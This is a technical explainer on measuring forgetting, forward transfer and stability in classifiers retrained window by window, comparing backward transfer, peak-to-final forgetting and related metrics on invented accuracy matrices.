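# Measuring forgetting, forward transfer and stability in classifiers that are retrained over time

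## How a classifier is tested when it is retrained window by window

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. It might sort e-mails into spam and legitimate mail, files into malicious and harmless software, or photographs by the kind of object they show. Engineers build a classifier by training a model on correctly labeled examples. In the textbook case, they train it once and test it on examples held out from the same collection. Many classifiers in use, however, receive new data every day, such as e-mails, malware or card payments. People label some of it, and the operator retrains the model on the new data.

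After a year of retraining, a single accuracy figure no longer describes the model. Its accuracy differs between last year's data, last week's data and next week's data, and every retraining can change all three. The model may lose accuracy on older data, do badly on the next period, or vary widely in accuracy from one period to the next. Two research fields have tests for such models. Researchers in continual learning, which grew up around neural networks, mostly study how much a model retains, while researchers in stream learning study how fast it adapts. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fields' different test procedures to this difference in aims.

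### Concept drift and catastrophic forgetting

Concept drift is a change over time in the inputs, the classes, or the correct label for a given input. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, write the data at time t as a joint probability distribution P_t(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y, and define drift as any difference in that distribution between two times. The drift is "real" if P(Y|X) changes, so that the same input now needs a different label, as when readers start reporting a newsletter they once wanted as spam. It is "virtual" if only P(X) changes, as when spam appears in a new language. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains that an operator can detect a change in the inputs without any labels, but usually needs fresh labels to detect a change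 in the correct answers.

Some drift is deliberate. According to research cited in *Trident* (2026), malware developers often upload early versions of their work to public detection services such as VirusTotal and rework the code until nothing flags it. Other drift is slow and unintended. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2022) sorted photographs from 2004 to 2014 by date, and over that decade "camera" came to include smartphone cameras.

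Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose, quickly and drastically, what it had learned before when it trains on something new. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors on the new data, which is likely to push them away from the values that suited the old data. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) covers the early history. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues guessed that the damage would be mild because the many small parameter changes would mostly cancel out. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990 showed that they do not. The same network can learn old and new material well if it sees them mixed together, so lack of capacity is not the explanation. A popular remedy is therefore replay, in which the learner stores some old examples and trains on them alongside the new ones. Many companies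 go further and periodically retrain from scratch on all the data, despite the cost.

How much a classifier forgets depends on what changes. Cossu and colleagues describe how a network that learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and so on, ends up with almost no accuracy on the earlier digits. A spam filter usually forgets less because its two classes stay the same while the inputs change. Mai, Li and colleagues (2021) call this setting domain-incremental in *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification*, and it matters most here.

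Drift and forgetting can both lower accuracy, and an overall average cannot distinguish between them. Van de Ven and colleagues give the extreme case of two models, one scoring 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, and the other scoring the reverse. Their averages are the same, although the first model has forgotten everything from the first task and the second model has learned nothing new.

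### The accuracy matrix

To keep such cases apart, the evaluator first cuts the stream into windows. A window is one period of data, such as a week, a month or a fixed number of items; researchers also call it a task, an experience or a bucket. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) sorted Android malware by date and cut it into batches of 50. In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) cut 40 weeks of network traffic into windows of 9, 30 or 44 days, and found that this choice alone changed the amount of forgetting they measured. After each window's labelled data arrive, the classifier goes through a training step called an update. Update 1 follows window 1, and so on up to update T after window T.

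Most of the field records test results the way Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) do in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*. They assume a separate test set for each of the T windows. After every update, they score the model on all T test sets, including those from windows it has not reached yet. The results form a T × T accuracy matrix R, where R(i,j) is the model's accuracy on window j after update i.

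Here is such a matrix for five windows, with invented figures in percent. The learner is "newest-only", meaning that at each update it trains further on only the latest window.

| Newest-only | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 90 | 80 | 74 | 70 | 66 |
| After update 2 | 82 | 91 | 83 | 75 | 71 |
| After update 3 | 76 | 84 | 90 | 82 | 76 |
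| After update 4 | 71 | 78 | 85 | 92 | 84 |
| After update 5 | 68 | 73 | 79 | 86 | 91 |

Each row gives one model's results on different data, and each column gives different models' results on the same data.

The diagonal, from 90 at the top left to 91 at the bottom right, shows the model's accuracy on each window just after training on it. This measures how well the model learns new material. This model does so very well, scoring 90 to 92 every time.

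The entries below the diagonal are the scores of later models on earlier windows. In column 1, the scores are 90, 82, 76, 71 and 68. The test items are the same each time, so the 22-point drop must come from the training in between. One measure that uses these scores, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer, compares the bottom row with the diagonal.

The entries just right of the diagonal (80, 83, 82 and 84) are the model's scores on the next window before it has trained on any of that window's data. If the operator updates the model once per window, users get roughly this accuracy, because a model in service always works on data newer than its training data. On the CLEAR photographs, Lin and colleagues found that this next-window accuracy was consistently lower than the accuracy on the diagonal.

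Entries further to the right are for a model that is two or more windows out of date. R(1,5) is 66, so a model trained on window 1 and never updated would have fallen to 66 by window 5. The evaluator can't fill in these entries at the time of the update because the later data don't exist yet. They have to keep a copy of every model until the data arrive, or rerun the whole history from an archive.

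Some studies fill only part of the table. With 100 windows, the table has 10,000 entries, and *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), which uses a stream of that length, covers only the 5,050 on and below the diagonal. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest testing more than once per window, which adds rows and turns each column into a learning curve. The order of the indices also differs between papers. Cossu and colleagues put the test window first and the training step second, so the entries below the diagonal in their table are above it here.

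### Three learners to compare

A matrix is more informative when compared with another one. The second learner uses replay, which means that at each update it trains on the latest window together with stored older data.

| Replay | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After update 1 | 90 | 80 | 74 | 70 | 66 |
| After update 2 | 89 | 87 | 80 | 75 | 72 |
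| After update 3 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 80 | 76 |
| After update 4 | 88 | 87 | 85 | 87 | 82 |
| After update 5 | 88 | 85 | 85 | 86 | 87 |

The third learner is frozen. It trains on window 1 and never again, so all its rows are alike.

| Frozen | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 | Window 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After updates 1 to 5 | 90 | 80 | 74 | 70 | 66 |

All three learners closely resemble ones in earlier work. *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* (Díaz-Rodríguez, Filliat and colleagues, 2018) uses the newest-only learner as its lower baseline, under the name "naïve". Its upper baseline retrains from scratch on all data so far, which is replay with unlimited storage. The frozen learner is the "static" scenario of Berruz Chungata and colleagues.

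The first row is the same in all three tables because the learners do not differ until window 2 arrives. R(5,1) measures how well the final model handles the oldest data, and it is 68 for newest-only, 88 for replay and 90 for frozen. R(5,5) measures how well the final model handles the newest data, and the scores, in the same order, are 91, 87 and 66. R(4,5) measures how well each learner handles window 5 before any training on it, and the scores are 84, 82 and 66. The frozen learner scores highest on the oldest data and lowest on the other two measures. Its 90 is not evidence that it can learn new data without forgetting, because it was never retrained after window 1.

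The frozen row isolates drift because its model is constant, so the drop from 90 to 66 comes from the data. The newest-only learner reaches 90 or more on each of the later windows after training, which suggests that those windows are not simply harder to classify.

Small differences in score may be due to chance. In the replay table, R(3,1) is 91, one point above R(1,1), which may mean that training on windows 2 and 3 helped with window 1. But when a test set is small, a single item can change the score by more than that. Each test set in the malware study by Berruz Chungata and colleagues holds 40 items, so one item is worth 2.5 points.

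The matrix also makes it easier to see what a study has measured. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compare a static scenario with periodic retraining, in which they fit a fresh model to every batch. Their accuracy is the average of the first row of R for the static scenario and the average of the diagonal for periodic retraining. Neither average includes the entries below the diagonal, so the comparison can show that retraining improves accuracy on current malware, but not whether the retrained models would still catch the old kinds.

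### Held-out and test-then-train protocols

Where do the test items come from? There are two common answers, and they decide which parts of R an evaluator can fill in. The held-out protocol, usual in continual learning, goes like this:

1. When the labelled data of window i arrive, the evaluator splits them into a training part and a test part.
2. The learner makes update i with the training part, plus any older training data it has stored.
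3. The evaluator scores the new model on the test parts of all windows, which gives row i of R.
4. The test part stays out of every later update as well.

In the held-out half of their experiments, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned 70% of each window to training and 30% to testing. Berruz Chungata and colleagues split each batch by date, training on the first 30 samples and testing on the last 20, so the test samples were newer than the training samples. Even when test data is kept out of training, it can still leak through the evaluator's choice of settings. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned their models on the test samples because the batches were too small to spare any more data, and they say the resulting accuracies are an upper bound and don't represent a realistic deployment. Filat and colleagues avoid this problem by using 80% of the data for training, 10% for tuning and 10%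 for testing.

The test-then-train protocol comes from stream learning, where it also goes by the name of prequential evaluation:

1. When window i+1 arrives, the current model, which has had i updates, predicts a label for every item in it.
2. Once the true labels are known, the evaluator works out the accuracy. This is R(i,i+1).
3. The learner then makes update i+1 with the whole window.
4. The next window arrives and the cycle starts again.

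The test-then-train cycle originally ran one item at a time. The standard treatment is *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, in which Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012) point out that a running average over the whole stream is pessimistic because it still counts the mistakes the model made when it had seen almost no data. They propose to average over recent items only, or to give old errors less weight over time. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) works in whole windows, a compromise between single items and held-out sets. Windows also suit fields such as fraud detection, where labels can arrive late, because the operator can keep items in a buffer until their labels arrive and then test and train on the batch. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) calls this procedure interleaved chunks.

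Test-then-train uses every labelled item for both training and testing. In CLEAR, that means all 3,300 labelled photographs per window, whereas the 70/30 split leaves 2,310 for training and 990 for testing. The drawback, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, is that no clean test data remain for old windows. By update j the learner has trained on every item in window j, so the diagonal and everything below it would be scores on training data. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* reports such scores because it studies memorization. They would be misleading for a spam filter, because one that had only stored its old messages could get full marks on past windows and still miss a reworded copy of the same spam. The held-out protocol trains on less data but can measure a drop on earlier windows, which test-then-train cannot.

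In the stream literature, "holdout" also has a narrower sense. For the periodic holdout test that Haug and colleagues describe, the evaluator refreshes the test set as the stream moves on so that it represents current data. This test therefore doesn't measure performance on old windows either.

The two protocols can be used together, as Cossu and colleagues suggest. An evaluator can first score the current model on an entire new window, then split that window into training and test parts. The three matrices above require held-out test sets because they have entries on and below the diagonal.

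### Scores other than accuracy

Accuracy is a poor score when one class is rare. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a model that approves every payment is 99% accurate. Haug and colleagues recommend other scores for such data, including F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found, and AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive item above a random negative one. The matrix works the same way with any of these scores. *FreeMOCA* (2026) fills it with accuracy for malware classifiers, and *InCLAD* (2026) with AUC for a system that looks for defects in industrial products. The choice of score can change the result, though. AUC depends only on how the model ranks the items, so it can stay the same while accuracy falls because a fixed alarm threshold no longer suits the data.

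Lower is better for an error measure, so the sign of backward transfer can mean different things in different papers. *MCLC-NET* (2026), on counting plant leaves, fills the matrix with mean squared error and treats lower values of backward transfer as better. Filat and colleagues also use mean squared error but reverse the subtraction, so that higher is better, as with accuracy. A backward transfer of −2 is therefore a good result in the first paper and a bad one in the second.

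## Measures of performance lost on earlier windows

To measure forgetting, an evaluator compares a later score on an old window with an earlier score on the same window, both from one column of the accuracy matrix. The earlier score can be the one just after training on that window or the best so far, and the evaluator can compare it with only the last score or with all the later ones. Researchers have made different choices and have sometimes given different measures the same name.

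### Backward transfer

The usual choice is the backward transfer (BWT) of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, which compares the final model with the model just after training on each window:

BWT = 1/(T−1) × Σ [R(T,j) − R(j,j)], summed over j = 1 to T−1

BWT excludes the last window because no update has followed it. For the newest-only learner, the four differences are −22, −18, −11 and −6, so BWT is −14.25. Reversing the sign gives the backward drop, an average loss of 14.25 points per earlier window. For replay, the differences are −2, −2, −1 and −1, so BWT is −1.5. The frozen learner has a BWT of 0, but only because it never trained after window 1.

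BWT is positive when later training improves the scores on earlier windows. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato saw this with their method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), which stores some old examples and adjusts any update that would raise the error on them. They tested it on 20 tasks made from handwritten digits, rotated differently in each task. After one pass through the data, GEM had a BWT of +5 points.

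### How BWT relates to final accuracy

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report BWT beside the final average accuracy, which is the mean of the bottom row of R. A third number, learning accuracy, is the mean of the diagonal. These three are tied together. Subtract the diagonal from the bottom row, window by window, and the last difference is zero because R(T,T) belongs to both. The other T−1 differences are the ones in the BWT formula, so they add up to (T−1) × BWT. Dividing by T gives:

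final average accuracy = learning accuracy + (T−1)/T × BWT

| | Learning accuracy | 4/5 × BWT | Final average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-only | 90.8 | −11.4 | 79.4 |
| Replay | 87.4 | −1.2 | 86.2 |
| Frozen | 76.0 | 0 | 76.0 |

Newest-only is 3.4 points ahead of replay on learning and 10.2 points behind on retention, so it finishes 6.8 points behind.

Any two of learning accuracy, BWT and final accuracy determine the third. Reporting all three is still useful, as *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) does, because readers can use the third to check the arithmetic. But the three numbers amount to only two pieces of evidence. If a method has the same learning accuracy as its rival and a better BWT, its better final accuracy follows from the better BWT and is not a separate success.

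The identity can also be used to calculate learning accuracy when a paper doesn't report it. On the rotated digits, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network with no protection against forgetting. With one pass through each task's data, its final accuracy was 53% and its BWT was −8 points. With five passes, the figures were 43% and −40. They conclude that extra passes make forgetting worse. For 20 tasks, the identity gives a learning accuracy of about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. The extra passes therefore raised learning accuracy by about 20 points, but the network forgot so much more that its final accuracy was 10 points lower.

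When two models have similar final accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato propose preferring the one with the larger BWT and forward transfer. But if final accuracy is equal, the model with the larger BWT must have the lower learning accuracy, so the BWT part of the rule favors the model that learned new windows less well. This may be sensible if the stream is going to continue, since the model that has forgotten less so far may also forget less later, but it's a poor rule for a spam filter whose users mostly care about this week's spam.

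### Peak-to-final forgetting

BWT uses only two entries from each column, the one on the diagonal and the one at the bottom. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, object that this leaves out everything in between. They give the example of a task on which accuracy goes from 0.7 to 0.8, then to 0.6 and 0.5. The BWT comparison shows a loss of 0.2, although the model had reached 0.8 and has lost 0.3 since. They therefore start from the best earlier score:

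forgetting on window j = max R(l,j) − R(T,j), with the maximum over updates l = 1 to T−1

Peak-to-final forgetting is the mean drop from peak to final accuracy over the T−1 earlier windows. For newest-only it is 14.25, the same as the backward drop, because accuracy on every window falls steadily after training. For replay it is 1.75, compared with a backward drop of 1.5, because accuracy on window 1 rose to 91 after update 3, which makes the loss there 3 points instead of 2. The frozen learner again scores 0.

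The extra quarter of a point for replay comes from a single score of 91, which may be luck. Any measure that uses a maximum has this weakness. If accuracy on an old window only fluctuates randomly between updates, the highest of 50 scores will usually be above the typical score, so the measure will show forgetting where there is none. This effect grows with the length of the stream.

Peak-to-final forgetting is always at least as large as the backward drop. The peak is the maximum of a set of scores that includes R(j,j), so it is at least as high as R(j,j), and both measures subtract the same final score, R(T,j). *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues, 2026) points out the same inequality, and in its results the two measures are mirror images for nearly every method.

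The gap between peak-to-final forgetting and BWT can be large enough to matter. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, fine-tuned a language model on six text tasks in turn. With plain sequential training, peak-to-final forgetting was 3.42 points and BWT was −2.11. With their full method, forgetting was 1.50 and BWT was +0.38. On average, that model's final scores were slightly above its just-trained scores but 1.5 points below its best ones, so BWT alone would not reveal the forgetting.

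Forgetting can be negative only if the evaluator leaves the final update out when finding the peak, because no score can be higher than a maximum that includes it. Suppose the replay stream had stopped after update 3, with successive scores on window 1 of 90, 89 and 91. Chaudhry and colleagues leave out the final update, so the peak is 90 and forgetting is −1, which they interpret as positive backward transfer. With the final update included, the peak is 91 and forgetting is 0.

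The choice of definition also changes the average. After update 3, replay has lost one point on window 2. Under the first definition, the gain on window 1 cancels this loss, so the mean is 0. Under the second, the mean is 0.5.

Recent work differs on whether the peak can come from the final update, and so on whether the measure can be negative. *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning*, a 2024 survey, gives the range as −1 to 1, like Chaudhry and colleagues. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) also leaves out the final update, but takes the peak from update j onward, when the model first trains on window j, rather than from update 1 as Chaudhry and colleagues do. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues include the final update in *Source code for utils.metrics*, a file in the Mammoth software library for continual-learning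 experiments. Mamalakis and colleagues describe their version as non-negative. Smith and colleagues leave the final update out of their formula but state that the result is at least zero, which doesn't follow, because a new high at the final update would make it negative.

### Averaging over all updates

Both measures so far judge the whole stream by the final model. If the last window happened to be an odd one, the last update may have done unusual damage. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues argue that an evaluator should follow retention throughout the stream, and they average over every entry below the diagonal:

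all-updates BWT = 2/(T(T−1)) × Σ [R(i,j) − R(j,j)], summed over all pairs with i > j

With five windows there are ten such entries. The result is −12.3 for newest-only, −1.0 for replay and 0 for frozen.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues then split this number into two scores, each between 0 and 1, with higher being better. "Remembering" is 1 minus any loss, and "positive backward transfer" is any gain. They tested these measures on photographs of 100 kinds of object, which arrived ten kinds at a time. The learner trained only on the newest data had a remembering score of 0.67, or an average loss of 33 points. The learner retrained from scratch on all data so far had a remembering score of 1.00 and a positive backward transfer of 0.07.

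Backward transfer is split into positive and negative parts after averaging, when gains and losses have already canceled each other. Replay gained a point on window 1 after update 3, but its average backward transfer is negative, so its positive backward transfer is 0.

### Forgetting by age

For newest-only, the all-updates average is −12.3, a smaller loss than the BWT of −14.25, because it gives more weight to recently learned windows. A window's age is the number of updates since the model trained on it, so at the end of the example, window 4 has age 1 and window 1 has age 4. BWT includes each age from 1 to 4 once. The all-updates average has ten entries, of which four have age 1 and only one has age 4.

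An evaluator can avoid this by computing a separate average for each age a:

drop at age a = 1/(T−a) × Σ [R(j,j) − R(j+a,j)], summed over j = 1 to T−a

| Updates since training | Newest-only | Replay | Windows in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 2 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 18.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 1 |

The newest-only learner loses about six points per update at first and is still losing at age 4. Replay loses a point or two and then stays roughly level. The figures for high ages are the least certain because they come from the fewest windows, and the last row uses only window 1.

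A single average can hide such a difference. Suppose one learner loses 10 points on a window at the first update after training on it and nothing more, while another loses 4 points at every update. Over five windows, both have a BWT of −10. The all-updates average is −10 for the first and −8 for the second, so the second scores better. Ten updates after training, however, the first learner would still be down 10 points and the second would be down 40.

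For the same reason, BWT depends on the length of the stream. The newest-only learner's BWT is −8 after update 2, and −10.5, −12.3 and −14.25 after updates 3, 4 and 5. It falls because the windows become older on average as updates accumulate. The learner doesn't forget faster, since the loss at age 1 stays between 5 and 8 points. A BWT from a study with five windows is therefore not comparable with one from a study with fifty, unless forgetting stops early.

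*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures forgetting by age in a system whose language model never changes, but which keeps an external text memory of past tasks and updates it after each one. BWT(t) is the average change in accuracy on a task after t memory updates. F(t) is the drop from the best score within those t updates to the score after the last one.

The starting point for BWT(t) differs from the diagonal of R because the system answers each task before it stores any feedback on it. BWT(1) therefore includes the benefit of having just seen the task, yet it was often below 5 points and sometimes negative. BWT(t) was often positive for small t, but for most methods it fluctuated or shrank as t grew, while forgetting generally increased. For one simple method, which shows the model only its most recent tasks, BWT(t) could turn negative once a task was no longer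 among them. An average over all t would have obscured this drop by combining it with the early gains.

Calculating F(t) exactly takes a lot of computation because it requires a score for every old task under every later memory. Dong and colleagues test only at certain values of t and take the best score among those. This can miss a peak between two tests and understate forgetting. An accuracy matrix avoids this problem because it already contains all the scores.

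### Relative losses and ratios to a jointly trained model

A drop of ten points is more serious for a model that started at 60% than for one that started at 95%. Relative forgetting takes account of this by dividing each drop by the starting score:

relative forgetting on window j = [R(j,j) − R(T,j)] / R(j,j)

The mean over earlier windows is 15.7% for newest-only and 1.7% for replay. These figures are close to the plain drops because the starting scores are all near 90.

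However, a classifier can get some answers right by guessing. With two equally common classes, a model that has learned nothing scores about 50%, so a model that falls from 90% to 68% has lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. The evaluator can account for this by subtracting the guessing score from R(j,j) in the denominator. By this measure, newest-only has lost 35% of its accuracy above chance, and replay has lost 4%. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues mention a forgetting ratio by Serrà and colleagues that also uses an untrained model's accuracy as a lower bound.

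Another option is to compare the learner with a model that had all the data at once. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017), by Kemker and colleagues, introduces three scores, of which two are ratios to the accuracy of such an offline model. Ω_base covers the first window only. It is the mean accuracy on that window after each later update, divided by the offline model's accuracy on it:

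Ω_base = 1/(T−1) × Σ R(i,1) / α_ideal, summed over i = 2 to T

Ω_all does the same with accuracy on all the data so far, so it reflects both retention and new learning. The third score, Ω_new, is the accuracy on each new window right after training.

If an offline model, trained on all the data at once, scores 92 on window 1 of the example, Ω_base is 0.81 for newest-only, 0.97 for replay and 0.98 for frozen. A value of 1 means that the learner did as well as the offline model, and a value above 1 means that it did better. Dividing by the offline model's score makes results from easy and hard datasets easier to compare.

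Ω_all fails when its baseline, the offline model, is no better than guessing. *A comprehensive, application-oriented study of catastrophic forgetting in DNNs* (2019) recalculated its results with Ω_all and found an apparent improvement for two simple image networks on one dataset. The dataset was too hard for those networks, so the baseline was at chance level and a small random fluctuation was enough to raise the ratio. The study therefore prints the baseline accuracy next to every ratio, which lets readers tell which ratios are meaningful. Other papers would benefit from doing the same.

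### One name for several quantities

In the CLEAR benchmark of dated photographs, Lin and colleagues also report a "backward transfer", but they define it as the mean of the entries below the diagonal, which is a level of accuracy rather than a change in accuracy. On the running example it comes to 78.2 for newest-only, 87.0 for replay and 81.8 for frozen. One of the networks they tested has a backward transfer of 76.5%, meaning that it classified about three quarters of the older photographs correctly. Under Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's definition, the same figure would mean that accuracy on old data had risen by an average of 76.5 percentage points.

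The level and the all-updates average use the same entries of R, except that the all-updates average also subtracts the just-trained scores. For newest-only, the level is 78.2 and the just-trained scores average 90.5, counting each once for every later test on its window, so the all-updates average is 78.2 − 90.5 = −12.3. A learner can therefore get a high level by learning well or by forgetting little. The two measures can also rank learners differently. Frozen ranks first and replay second on the all-updates average, but they swap places on the level.

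Papers also use "forgetting" for different measures. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for the backward drop, the just-trained score minus the final score, which can be negative. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) uses it for the drop on the first task alone, and uses "BWT" for the all-updates average. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* calls the backward drop "negative backward transfer" and treats lower values as better. Newest-only would have a negative backward transfer of +14.25 by that definition.

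| Measure | Newest-only | Replay | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWT | −14.25 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Backward drop, or "negative backward transfer" | 14.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Peak-to-final forgetting | 14.25 | 1.75 | 0 |
| All-updates average | −12.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Drop on window 1 alone | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean level below the diagonal | 78.2 | 87.0 | 81.8 |

Smith and colleagues and Liu and colleagues still report the original BWT in 2026, each together with peak-to-final forgetting. *FreeMOCA*, a paper on malware, instead follows Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues and averages over all updates. It defines forgetting as the size of BWT when BWT is negative and as zero otherwise, so the BWT and forgetting columns in its results should always be consistent. They are consistent for the paper's own method, but not for any of the methods it is compared with. For example, elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes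 changes to parameters that mattered for earlier data, has a BWT of −0.4059 on Windows malware but a forgetting score of 0.4482. Another method has a positive BWT on Android malware, so its forgetting score should be zero, but the paper reports 0.0589.

The competitors' forgetting scores probably come from a different formula, so the forgetting column is not a fair comparison. The BWT column is safer because the remembering scores in the same table are consistent with it.

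## What a drop on earlier windows does and does not show

In the running example, the frozen learner has the smallest backward drop of the three, 0, but also the lowest final accuracy. The measure can mislead in other ways too. A drop may be small because equally large gains offset large losses, or because accuracy collapsed and recovered between tests. A drop may be large because of a fault in the last layer of a network that has kept most of what it learned, or because the labels are out of date. Each problem has a remedy, but some remedies need a lot of extra labelling or computing.

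### Learners with nothing to lose

A model can lose only accuracy it once had, so a small drop on earlier windows does not show that the model is accurate. In their rotated-digits test, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato include a baseline that trains a separate small network for each of the 20 tasks and never changes it afterwards, so its BWT must be 0. With one pass through the data, this baseline's final accuracy was 56%, while their own method, GEM, reached 86% with a BWT of +5 points. With five passes, GEM's BWT fell to −2 points, so ranking by BWT alone would put the baseline first, even though its accuracy was 67% and GEM's was 89%.

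Smith and colleagues found a more extreme case with Learning without Forgetting, a method that trains a network to keep giving its previous version's answers while it learns from new data. On handwritten digits that arrived in five pairs, it had the best BWT of the methods they compared, +0.1 points, but a final accuracy of 24.2%. Their own method had a BWT of −1.2 and a final accuracy of 98.3%. Because the BWT of Learning without Forgetting was so close to zero, its learning accuracy must also have been about 24%. A network would score roughly that if it learned the first pair of digits and almost nothing afterwards.

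Chaudhry and colleagues call this inability to learn new material intransigence. To measure it, they train a reference model on the data from all windows so far, mixed together, and compare the two models on the newest window:

intransigence on window j = A*(j) − R(j,j)

Here A*(j) is the reference model's accuracy on window j, and lower values are better. Suppose that the reference model scores 92 on every new window of the running example. The frozen learner's intransigence then grows from 2 on window 1 to 26 on window 5. Chaudhry and colleagues report the figure for the last window only, but a mean over all windows depends less on one test set. It also combines neatly with the backward drop:

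| | Mean intransigence | 4/5 × backward drop | Final accuracy below 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest-only | 1.2 | 11.4 | 12.6 |
| Replay | 4.6 | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| Frozen | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |

The first two columns add up to the third, so the table splits each learner's shortfall into what it never learned and what it lost later. If all methods share one reference model, mean intransigence ranks them exactly as learning accuracy does. The reference model provides a scale for judging scores. A score of 80 on a new window is poor if the reference model gets 92, and as good as can be expected if it also gets 80.

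Choosing a classifier by its forgetting score alone can mean choosing the less accurate one, as an experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues shows. They also used five pairs of digits, and the network had to choose among all the digits it had seen. One method, path integral, limits changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks. Its forgetting was only 0.11, but its intransigence was 0.80 and its final accuracy 57.6%. When the method also stored and replayed ten images of each earlier digit, forgetting rose to 0.24, but intransigence fell to 0.05 and accuracy rose to 78.7%.

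Intransigence isn't enough on its own either. A network that tends to predict the newest classes will do well on the newest window, perhaps better than a reference model that treats all classes evenly. With 100 kinds of object split into ten groups, a network with no protection against forgetting beat the reference model by 6 points on the last group, but its average accuracy over all ten groups was 10.2%.

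### Gains that cancel losses

The replay learner scores 88 on window 1 after both update 4 and update 5, but the two models may be right about different items. Suppose a test set has 1,000 e-mails, and an update makes the filter wrong on 60 it used to get right and right on 40 it used to get wrong. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, although the filter has changed its answer on 100 e-mails. If the 60 are all statements from one bank, its customers have a serious problem that is hard to see in the average.

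Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the two groups separately. They compared language models before and after further training, in almost 30 combinations of model and training, on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. Their argument is that items of knowledge are not interchangeable, since knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. For N questions, they define:

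F = (number right before and wrong after) / N

BT = (number wrong before and right after) / N

The ordinary drop in accuracy is F − BT. In the e-mail example, F is 6% and BT is 4%.

Some of these changes are luck. A model that guessed correctly the first time may guess wrongly the second time without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among k options. A guess is then wrong k−1 times out of k, so there is one lucky right answer for every k−1 wrong ones. If accuracy is a, the share of lucky answers is (1−a)/(k−1). A lucky answer looks like a loss if the later answer is wrong, which gives:

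F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k−1) × (1 − a_after)

They subtract this from F and set any negative result to zero. The formula for chance gains gives the same number, so the correction shrinks both counts equally. If the e-mail filter has two classes and its accuracy fell from 90% to 88%, F_chance is 0.10 × 0.12, or 1.2%. That is 12 e-mails, which leaves 48 losses and 28 gains. With more options, luck matters less. For a fall from 80% to 70% on four-option questions, with no gains, the formula takes off 2 points and leaves 8. (Harmon and colleagues give about 6 for this example, which doesn't match their formula.)

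The correction is probably too small in many cases. It multiplies by the overall error rate, which assumes that items the model guessed the first time are no more likely than others to be wrong the second time. But a model will often be unsure about the same hard items both times. For example, a two-class model might know half the items and guess on the other half, both before and after an update that changes nothing. It is right on 75% of items each time, and 12.5% of items go from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 6.25%, so the other 6.25% is still counted as forgetting.

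A spam filter doesn't guess evenly between its classes either, so its operator may prefer to measure directly how many answers change when no new data have arrived. The operator can get a rough baseline by training the same model twice on the same data from different random starting points and counting the items that the two versions classify differently.

Harmon and colleagues report losses and gains large enough to matter. After further training on program code, a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen2.5 lost 7.6% of the answers and gained 6.2%, with the correction applied. On logic questions it lost 9.5% and gained 9.7%, so its average score would rise slightly. By comparison, INTELLECT-2, a model that seems to have changed very little in its further training, lost 1.3% and gained 1.4%.

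A newly wrong answer doesn't prove that the model has lost the knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues asked the code-trained models questions in a chat format, the models often added program code to their answers, and the scoring software had trouble finding the answer. Forgetting looked much worse than when the prompt included worked examples of the expected format.

### Features that survive a biased output layer

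Something similar can happen inside a classifier. Most layers of a neural network turn the input into a list of numbers, called features, and the final layer combines these into a score for each class. When a window contains only new classes, training raises their scores and lowers those of the absent classes. The network may then classify a handwritten 0 as an 8, though its features still separate 0s from 1s well.

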